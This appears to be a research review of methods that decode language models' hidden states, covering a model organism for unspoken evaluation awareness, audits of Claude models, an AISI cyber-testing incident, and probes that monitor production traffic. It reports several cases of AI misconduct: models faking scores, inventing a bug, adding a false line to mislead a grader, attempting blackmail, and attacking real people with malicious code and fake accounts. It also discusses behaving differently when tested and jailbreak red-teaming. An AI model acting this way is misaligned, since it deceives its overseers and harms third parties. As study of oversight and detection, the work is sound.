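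AObench also showed that some apparent failures of oracles come from how researchers score them. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, one oracle answered "No" in almost every case, so its accuracy was 50%. But its preference for "No" was weaker when the correct answer was "Yes", and scoring it by the strength of that preference gave an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also changed how oracles are trained, which made them less vague and less likely to make things up, but only marginally more capable.

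The objection still applies to ordinary question answering. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests a decoder designed to recover the source text instead of answering questions. The decoder has only 0.6 billion parameters and was applied to a model with 24 billion. It scored 0.520, compared with 0.496 for an activation oracle and 0.516 for a LatentQA decoder, both built on the larger model.

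### A model that marks the tests it recognizes

Each model described so far kept the same secret in nearly every conversation. A monitor for the coding agent needs to detect something that varies, such as whether the agent is thinking about deleting the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, also varies from one prompt to the next. Developers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning, but this can't distinguish a model that doesn't notice a test from one that notices but doesn't say so.

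Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it believes it is being tested, so that decoding methods can be checked against the signal. They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models put a section sign (§) in an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Qwen then used the marker but also discussed at length whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model edit out that discussion, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited reasoning and to use the marker on test questions but not on real users' requests.

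The resulting model rarely wrote that it was being tested, but still marked its answers. When told that it was an X100 model, it marked 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam for language models, and 14.8% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The researchers then tested whether decoders could predict the marker from earlier hidden states:

- **Ten probes.** Four came from contrasts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Six came from moments just before the original Qwen wrote that a prompt looked like a test.
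- **Twenty-two J-lens readouts.** These added up the probability of words such as "test" and "benchmark". Some then subtracted the probability of unrelated words, or of words such as "customer" and "production".
- **Activation oracles.** The researchers asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the scores of the two answers.

They built all of these on the original Qwen3.5-27B, so none could learn what the marker meant. They compared them on four datasets that had enough answers both with and without it. Besides WildChat, these were BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles; EvalAwareBench, which adds clues about testing to harmful requests; and Triggers, which consists of harmful tasks with placeholders that hint at a test. The decoders generally worked best on the hidden state just before the model began to reason. The table gives their AUCs there:

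| Dataset | Best probe | Best J-lens readout | J-lens with Anthropic's word list | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method recovers the label reliably. The medians that include BBH overstate performance, because a decoder could do well on BBH by detecting how the prompt began. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the marker with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the best probe, 0.657 for the best J-lens readout and 0.562 for the best oracle readout.

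The researchers also picked the best of many attempts after seeing the scores. To see how well a probe could score by luck, they tested 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. Their 95th-percentile score was 0.692, above the best real probe's median of 0.661. For the oracle, the researchers switched off its special training and again picked the best of 18 readouts. The median was 0.580, compared with 0.632 with the training on, so the training had added little.

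The J-lens result on WildChat is the most encouraging, since its score of 0.821 is well above guessing and the quirk in BBH can't explain it. But some WildChat users paste in exam questions, and a program that read only the prompt might identify those equally well. The lens also failed on Triggers, where its best readout scored 0.516.

One of the probes also worked much better for steering than for detection. Donnelly and colleagues took its direction from 16 pairs of sentences about testing and real use. Adding this direction to the hidden states raised the share of marked answers on Triggers from 4.8% to 45.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. But when used as a detector on the same dataset, the direction had an AUC of 0.443, slightly worse than guessing. Evidently, a researcher can use a direction to make the model mark its answers even if that direction doesn't reveal when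 the model will do so by itself.

### Whether the marker is a fair label

The results count against the decoders only if the marker tracks whether the model recognizes a test, and prompts changed the marker's frequency as expected. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the share of marked answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 94.3%. The share fell below 1% on every dataset when the prompt said that the model was not being evaluated.

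The marker also tracked one kind of test awareness in the original Qwen. On prompts that Qwen had flagged as looking like test questions, the marker appeared 72.4% of the time, against 16.5% on other prompts. But on prompts that Qwen had flagged as possible attempts by the user to test it, the marker appeared only 10.6% of the time, against 23.7% otherwise. The marker therefore seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam more than whether someone may be checking the model's behavior. The second kind matters more in safety tests, where a model might behave well only because it detects a possible trap.

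Even when told about the evaluation, the model marked only 6.3% of its answers on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks involving tools, perhaps because the format differed so much from its training examples. The model was therefore probably aware in some cases labelled as unaware.

Missing markers alone would not bring a good decoder down to 0.5, however. Suppose a model recognizes 35 out of 100 prompts as tests but marks only five of those, chosen at random. A perfect detector of recognition would rank each marked case above the 65 unrecognized ones, and above half of the 30 recognized but unmarked ones on average:

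AUC = (65 + ½ × 30) / 95 ≈ 0.84

The best result on Triggers was 0.527. To account for the whole gap, the omissions would have to be far from random, or the marker would often have to appear for some other reason.

Chance may also affect the label. Donnelly and colleagues used one response per prompt because the overall marker rate barely changed when they sampled again. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points over eight rounds. But a stable rate doesn't show that the same prompts get the marker each time. If every prompt had an independent 11.9% chance, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points, close to the observed 1.9. On BBH, chance would give 3.4 points and they found 1.1, so the marker there probably depends much more on the prompt. Eight rounds give only a rough estimate of these standard deviations. But if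 the EvalAwareBench labels are partly random, no decoder could predict them accurately before the model starts reasoning. Labels based on how often each prompt gets the marker would be fairer.

### Decoders built on the original model

Donnelly and colleagues built the decoders on the original Qwen, which was sensible because a probe trained on the marked answers might learn to predict a section sign without detecting awareness. But fine-tuning can move information to other directions or layers, and the researchers chose each probe's layer using the original model.

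This kind of transfer can work. The oracles that found Taboo words had also trained only on the original models, and the direction from the original Qwen could still steer the marker. A more specific problem may be that a model trained not to mention tests no longer enters the hidden states these decoders rely on, even if it still recognizes tests. Six of the probes learned to recognize the moment just before a model says that it is being tested, and the J-lens measures which words a hidden state makes more likely. Such a weakness would matter in practice, because a deployed model could also learn through training to keep quiet about being tested.

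To help settle this, researchers could train a probe on the modified model's hidden states as a positive control, with the marker as the label, and test it on new datasets. If that probe succeeded, the hidden states would contain the information, and the other probes probably failed because they didn't transfer to the modified model. If it failed too, the label or the choice of positions would be a more likely cause. The published results can't separate these possibilities because all the probes came from the original model.

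### Constant secrets and changing states

Finding a constant secret is easier than detecting a state that changes, partly because an investigator gets many chances. If a decoder's output includes the secret at 10% of the positions it reads, and these successes are independent, an investigator who reads 30 positions has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of seeing it at least once. They can also look for words that recur, accept only answers that agree, or compare the model with an earlier version. The 12% success rate in the Haiku audit could likewise be useful over many attempts, if the investigator can check each proposed explanation.

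Reading more conversations doesn't help in the same way when the state changes. If an agent considers deleting a test in only one session, the evidence has to come from that session. The decoder also has to distinguish it from sessions in which the same model reads similar text without considering deletion. A word that appears in every readout would reveal a constant secret, but it wouldn't help identify that session. The successes with Taboo and the reward-bias model therefore don't show how well the same methods would work as alarms.

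Planted traits may also be unusually easy to put into words. The invented Oxford study described the Haiku variant's secret in plain English, and some NLA descriptions mentioned the study by name. A habit that a model picks up through trial and error may never have had a name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to verbalize some information. Their example is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which other methods may still detect.

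Training a model on little besides one secret may also shift its hidden states towards that secret on every prompt. Ordinary conversation made up 90% of the Taboo models' training data to try to prevent this. Karvonen and colleagues still warn that their models differ from the originals in only a few ways, whereas normal training changes many things at once.

Donnelly and colleagues consider their test easy in some respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues and marked its awareness with a visible symbol. But they also trained the model not to discuss that awareness, which could have made the awareness harder to read than in a model that merely had no reason to mention it.

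## Audits of frontier models

Before releasing a model, developers audit it. People and AI agents put it through staged situations, look for bad behaviour and try to explain what they find. Nobody has planted a secret in such a model, so auditors have no known answer against which to score a decoder's output. They can only look for other evidence that should exist if the output is right. Anthropic's researchers have done this on several Claude models, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the Jacobian lens (J-lens).

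### Three cases from Claude audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one transcript, a user writes at three in the morning that their mother is asleep in the next room and that they are drinking vodka, and Opus replies in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

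Opus still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The languages named in the descriptions were also counted for five transcripts in which Opus had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language Opus went on to use appeared repeatedly. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so a general tendency to mention them can't explain the result.

This persistence made the researchers suspect the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would have learned to guess each user's native language from faint cues. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

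The faulty data is good evidence because it exists independently of any decoder, and it explains why Opus switched languages. It doesn't confirm when the idea of Russian first appeared in the hidden states, and two decoders gave different answers about that. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the second decoder, the J-lens, showed no specifically Russian words at the positions before "vodka". The champagne test can't settle the disagreement because it shows only that the model didn't need that one word.

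Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored its tools' results. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. It might have been deceiving the user, or it might have relied on its own calculation.

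The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem. Opus's answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly on the earlier result. The attribution graph, which can't invent sentences, thus found the same intermediate result as the NLA.

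The graph does not show whether Opus meant to deceive anyone, which is what matters for safety. Words about concealment are weak evidence of such intent. In a similar transcript, the J-lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The word may have come from those instructions, just as the coding agent has to represent "delete the test" in order to obey its instructions.

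During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was thinking about a grader and saw this line as a way to mislead it. The model's own text contained none of this. In a summary of the work, Anthropic writes that the NLA revealed Claude "internally thinking about how to avoid detection".

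The NLA's description of a motive does not establish that the motive was in the hidden state. The script contained a false denial that it used a macro, which is suspicious in itself, and an NLA that detected the denial might have made up a motive to explain it. In a follow-up experiment with a different model and a toy task, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a rule that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. Without the rule, Opus always gave an odd number. With the rule, it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions mentioned the reward, a suspicion that this was a test, and indecision between odd and even.

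The researchers then edited the descriptions at the last character of the rule, changing "reward" to "penalty", and used the edit to steer Opus at that position. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, and every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence than the couplet about the mouse, because the edit didn't introduce the answer. It also counts against the code Denamganaï imagined, in which "reward" and "penalty" are swapped, because under that code the edit would have pushed Opus towards even numbers. But small changes to the prompt altered Opus's behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also provides little evidence about Mythos Preview's motive. A more direct test would be to remove mentions of the grader from the descriptions of Mythos Preview's own hidden states and check whether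 the model still wrote the false line.

### Measuring unspoken test recognition

Auditors also need to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

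A single description could be a lucky guess, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such descriptions occur:

1. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. They generated an NLA description of the hidden state at each token.
3. A language model acting as grader decided whether each description referred to a test or benchmark.
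4. They counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions did.

A separate grader checked whether the model had said in its own text that it was being tested.

The first grader had to separate references to a test from descriptions of the task. It counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as aware, because SWE-bench is a well-known set of programming problems for testing models. It counted "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" as unaware. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades agreed with the grader's 97% of the time.

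That agreement confirms that the grader read the descriptions correctly, but the descriptions could still be wrong. The NLA is also a language model, and it might recognize a typical SWE-bench problem even if Opus had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this risk is lower than when asking Opus a follow-up question, because the NLA receives only one hidden state, not the whole conversation.

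The audit covered 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. NLA-measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Written awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

For comparison, the researchers applied the method to 50 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It flagged two (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had identified the subject correctly, but this was not evidence that Opus thought it was being tested. The researchers treated 4% as a rough level of background noise.

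This estimate is shaky. Two cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Counting a transcript as aware on the strength of one description also magnifies small errors. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,200, and the errors were independent, the share of flagged transcripts would be

1 − (1 − 1/1,200)⁵⁰ ≈ 4%

With one error in 500, it would be about 10%. Exam questions could therefore push an evaluation over the 5% threshold if they caused slightly more of these NLA errors than coding sessions do.

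On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Opus had expressed in writing. Sampling explains part of this gap. If a remark about being tested takes up 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But when the researchers looked at tokens right next to such remarks, which are the closest thing the study has to ground truth, the descriptions still didn't express awareness.

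### What a predicted shift can establish

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three comparisons in which that belief should be stronger or weaker, and checked whether the NLA measurements changed accordingly. First, they compared evaluations with real use. Second, they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test, using the difference between its hidden states on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched prompt that didn't. Third, they had Claude rewrite evaluation prompts to look like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

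Gurnee and colleagues later repeated these comparisons with a simple J-lens score:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

| Comparison | Expected awareness | NLA measurement | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations against real use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16, against 4% for Claude Code | Higher than Claude Code on 12 of 16 |
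| Steering towards or away from a test | Rises or falls | As expected on all 6 evaluations | As expected on all 6 |
| Realistic rewrites | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 evaluations | Lower on all 11, with statistical significance on 8 |

The measurements moved as predicted even when Opus wrote almost nothing about tests. The NLA's references to testing are therefore unlikely to be pure invention, and probably track recognition of a test or something that goes along with it.

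Evaluations differ from real use in subject and format, so a decoder that only detected exam-like text would pass the first comparison. Its output would also change when prompts were rewritten to be realistic, because the rewrites remove that format. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged but adds a "test" pattern at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so it mainly confirms that the NLA can detect an inserted pattern.

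None of the comparisons gives an error rate. If Opus recognized 40% of the original prompts as tests and 10% of the rewritten ones, a decoder that missed half of these cases and raised no false alarms would report a drop from 20% to 5%. A decoder that caught every case but also flagged 30% of the prompts Opus didn't recognize as tests would report a drop from 58% to 37%. Both decoders would report the predicted drop despite their large errors.

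Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a measurement of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measurements only to compare evaluations or conditions. Working out error rates would take labelled cases like those from Donnelly and colleagues' marker model, on which probes, the J-lens and activation oracles did poorly.

### When two decoders agree

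A second decoder can lend some support to the first one's findings if it makes different mistakes. Gurnee and colleagues compared their J-lens score with NLA descriptions at the start of each of Opus 4.6's turns in a set of audit transcripts, about 94,000 positions. The NLA method flagged 198 positions, or 0.2%, as showing unspoken awareness. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of 594 others with an AUC of 0.853.

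This is well above chance, but the two methods would disagree about most individual cases. If the scores for flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that included half of the positions the NLA flagged would also include about 6,500 others. The comparison can't show which decoder is right about those.

The J-lens and NLAs may also share mistakes. Anthropic published outside comments on the J-lens research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including comments from Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Nanda expects the two decoders to be correlated because both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary, but he thinks their agreement supports each of them somewhat. If the J-lens detected awareness in a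 test where the model said nothing, Nanda would raise his estimate of the probability of awareness "by a moderate amount".

The words in the score can also appear for other reasons. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fictional" often ranked high when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character. They suggest using a language model to filter out such cases, and they present the score only as a proof of concept.

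An AI auditor used the J-lens to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. It did about as well as with an NLA on four transcripts, including the rhyming couplet and the rigged tool. It did much worse on the Russian reply, where it scored 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9 with the NLA, and on the reward for even numbers, where it scored 4.5 against 10.0.

The answer key came from the NLA research, so the scores mostly measure how well the J-lens reproduces the NLA's findings. When the auditor saw no sign of Russian before "vodka", the scoring counted this as an error, although the NLA might have been wrong. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may be unreliable. The J-lens was also limited to a single layer, to match the NLA.

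### The Jacobian lens in alignment tests

Researchers also manually inspected the J-lens output in a blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model read emails about an executive's affair, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "scandal". When the model read that the executive planned to shut it down, "threat" and "survival" appeared. Just before the model's turn to respond, the words included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

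Gurnee and colleagues interpret the sequence as the model recognizing an opportunity for blackmail and then considering coercion. The readouts are good evidence that the model recognized the opportunity, which no email spelled out, but weaker evidence that it considered blackmail. A person who would never blackmail anyone could also notice that the emails would give a blackmailer leverage.

In other audits, the decoded words helped to explain something the model had done:

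- **Ignored search results.** An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, which alleged that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. At the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it.
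- **An invented bug.** Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.
- **Faked scores.** Instead of improving a system's performance, Opus 4.6 edited the file that recorded its score. The lens showed "manipulation" while it typed the false numbers, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.

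In the second and third cases, the actions alone reveal the misconduct, so they partially check the decoded words. These cases don't show how often "fake" appears when a model is doing nothing wrong, such as writing ordinary test data. Nanda was most impressed by the search results, because a reader might not have thought of prompt injection without the lens, but expects many false positives if people use the lens to monitor for hidden deception.

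### Removing the recognition of a test

In the Sonnet 4.5 blackmail test, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour. They listed words such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark" that had appeared in the readouts, and removed their directions from the hidden states in the middle layers at every position. They then ran six versions of the test 30 times each:

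| | Normal | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model says the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Most of the altered runs still ended without blackmail, often because the model reasoned that blackmail was wrong regardless of its situation. But the result suggests that a model can pass a safety test partly because it recognizes that it is being tested.

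Nanda points out a simpler explanation. Removing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word. If the model never writes that it is in a test, it can't use that statement in its later reasoning, which could change what it does. The intervention would then have worked by changing the written text rather than an unspoken belief.

The normal runs allow a rough check. About 52 of them didn't mention a test, and none of those ended in blackmail. In the altered runs, about 175 didn't mention one, and as many as 13 of these (7.4%) did end in blackmail. If silence alone led to blackmail 7.4% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 52 silent runs would be

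(1 − 0.074)⁵² ≈ 0.02

Silence therefore probably does not explain the whole change, and Nanda also expects some real effect. But this calculation treats the runs as independent, and runs in which the model stayed silent without the intervention may differ from those in which the intervention silenced it. Removing the same number of unrelated words would help show how much of the change came from general disruption.

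Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues includes a better comparison. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize its progress after a transcript in which it had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting it as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" also became more common in the J-lens readouts.

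Removing 176 of these words raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but left the original model's at 0.25. General damage can't easily explain this, because the removal would have damaged the original model too. On a second test of deception, the same kind of removal made both models more deceptive, but the trained model's score rose more (from 0.05 to 0.23) than the original's (from 0.38 to 0.48).

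### How far auditors can rely on the lens

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts that deserve a closer look, but don't consider it sufficient for monitoring. It has trouble with automatic behaviour and with ideas that have no one-word name. Some readouts also make no sense to them, and they haven't measured how often this happens. They can't predict which computations will pass through the part of the hidden state that the lens reads, so an auditor can't tell in advance whether a particular kind of plan would show up.

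Nanda similarly calls the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations but less useful for confirming them, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. Nanda's group also tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The tests on foreign languages and misspelled words worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. On factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step, replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step, so the test did not clearly show that the model used that step. Nanda suggests that these questions may have been too easy, and that errors in the replication or the model's weaker abilities may explain the other failures.

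### Investigating an incident

Recognizing the blackmail test seems to have restrained the model, but a similar belief may have had the opposite effect in a real incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

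A central question was whether the model believed its targets were real. AISI did not yet know the answer in August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies.

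These findings are based on the models' actions, writing and answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) separately examines the nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs that included unsanctioned actions.

Hidden states could help determine whether Mythos 5 believed its justification or only used it as an excuse. An investigator would need to read hidden states from before the model first mentioned a simulation, because "simulation" would probably appear in later ones once the model had written about it. The investigator would also need to compare replays in which the target was clearly real with ones in which it was clearly simulated.

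The intervention from the blackmail test could then provide a further check. If believing that the targets were simulated had made Mythos 5 more willing to attack, removing that belief should make attacks less common. If the attack rate stayed the same without the belief, the written justification probably had little influence on the decision.

Outside investigators may not be able to run such tests. METR, for example, relied on transcripts and other written records when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR has also agreed to investigate separate incidents in which Claude was connected to the internet by mistake during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic says METR's access includes conversations with employees and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

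Anyone who has the model's weights can run a transcript through it again and recover the hidden states, at least very nearly. An investigator without the weights would need the company to do this. The J-lens takes so little compute that the investigator can apply it to every token of a long transcript, and its output could help them choose the few passages worth examining with an NLA, which takes more compute.

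## Probes that monitor models in use

Audits cover a limited number of transcripts, usually before a release or after an incident. Probes, small classifiers that each detect one chosen property, take little enough compute to run on everything a model reads and writes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built them for their own models.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misaligned models and unauthorized actions by agents. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The system is meant to let people step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several safeguards, alongside alignment, isolated environments and measures that block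 actions outright.

OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to get past the monitors. With recorded incidents and simulated attacks, the testers already know what the monitors should flag. But incidents are recorded only if somebody notices them, so a high catch rate on those is weak evidence about the incidents nobody noticed. Traffic audits can find cases that the monitors missed, if the auditor can recognize them.

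### Anthropic's probe for weapons questions

Anthropic and Google DeepMind published detailed accounts of their probes in January 2026. Both companies' probes are meant to detect users seeking dangerous help, not models misbehaving on their own.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's probe, which detects exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token t, it joins the hidden states from all L layers into one long list and computes a weighted sum:

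score(t) = w · [h(1, t), h(2, t), …, h(L, t)] + b

Probes that read fewer layers miss more attacks, and reading every layer still takes little computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model used as a monitor.

The researchers tested a version of the probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 attempts to extract weapons information, all from people whose attempts they had not used in training. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. This rate nearly matched that of a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier made somewhat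 different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

The final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both. The probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Even if every flag was a mistake, the system would have wrongly refused one query in 2,000. The flag rate doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges the system missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

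Anthropic had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts, to look for misses. They found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in Anthropic's previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and by chance would find one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably at least as hard to break as the old one, and it uses 3.5% as much computation, but one weakness is too few to measure an improvement, and the questions and the rewards for attackers also changed between the tests.

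### Google's probe and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to check its defences. The findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

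The probe in this system can decide clear cases by itself. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- score ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask a language model to decide
- score ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as an attack

When the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The researchers tested the probes and Flash separately on nine kinds of prompt. The table compares Flash with a basic probe, which averages its score over all tokens, and the more elaborate probe that the researchers selected:

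| Kind of prompt | Error | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security question | False alarm | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversation | False alarm | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attack | Miss | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
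| Attack inside a very long prompt | Miss | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attack built up over several turns | Miss | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attack with a known jailbreak | Miss | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attack rewritten as a narrative | Miss | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted some of the misses. When setting the probes' thresholds, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless.

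The basic probe missed almost every attack inside a very long prompt because averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the evidence. Suppose a 900,000-token prompt contains a 100-token request for an attack, and those tokens score 10 each while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The selected probe averages over only ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which here is 10. But taking the highest result also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they contain more passages that could score high by mistake. One variant that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every attack in a long prompt but raised a false alarm on 44% of ordinary long prompts.

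The researchers trained both probes in the table only on short prompts and conversations, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They could fix the failure on long prompts without that expense, but only because they had tested for it. They write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Probes compared with monitors that read text

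In the Gemini results, neither kind of monitor was better on every type of input. The selected probe beat Flash on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, but Flash did much better on narratives and attacks spread over several turns.

For a more closely matched comparison, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained four probes on hidden states from layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B. The 20,000 training examples were responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, in equal numbers. They fine-tuned a smaller language model on the same examples to judge the text, and added Qwen3Guard, a ready-made safety monitor. The test used responses that Qwen2.5-32B wrote when users tried to jailbreak it. In the table, the last three columns cover monitors that watched each response as the model wrote it, and the rolling probe is one that takes the highest average over 16 tokens:

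| Monitor | AUC on finished responses | Harmful responses caught | Typical position of first alarm | False alarms on safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

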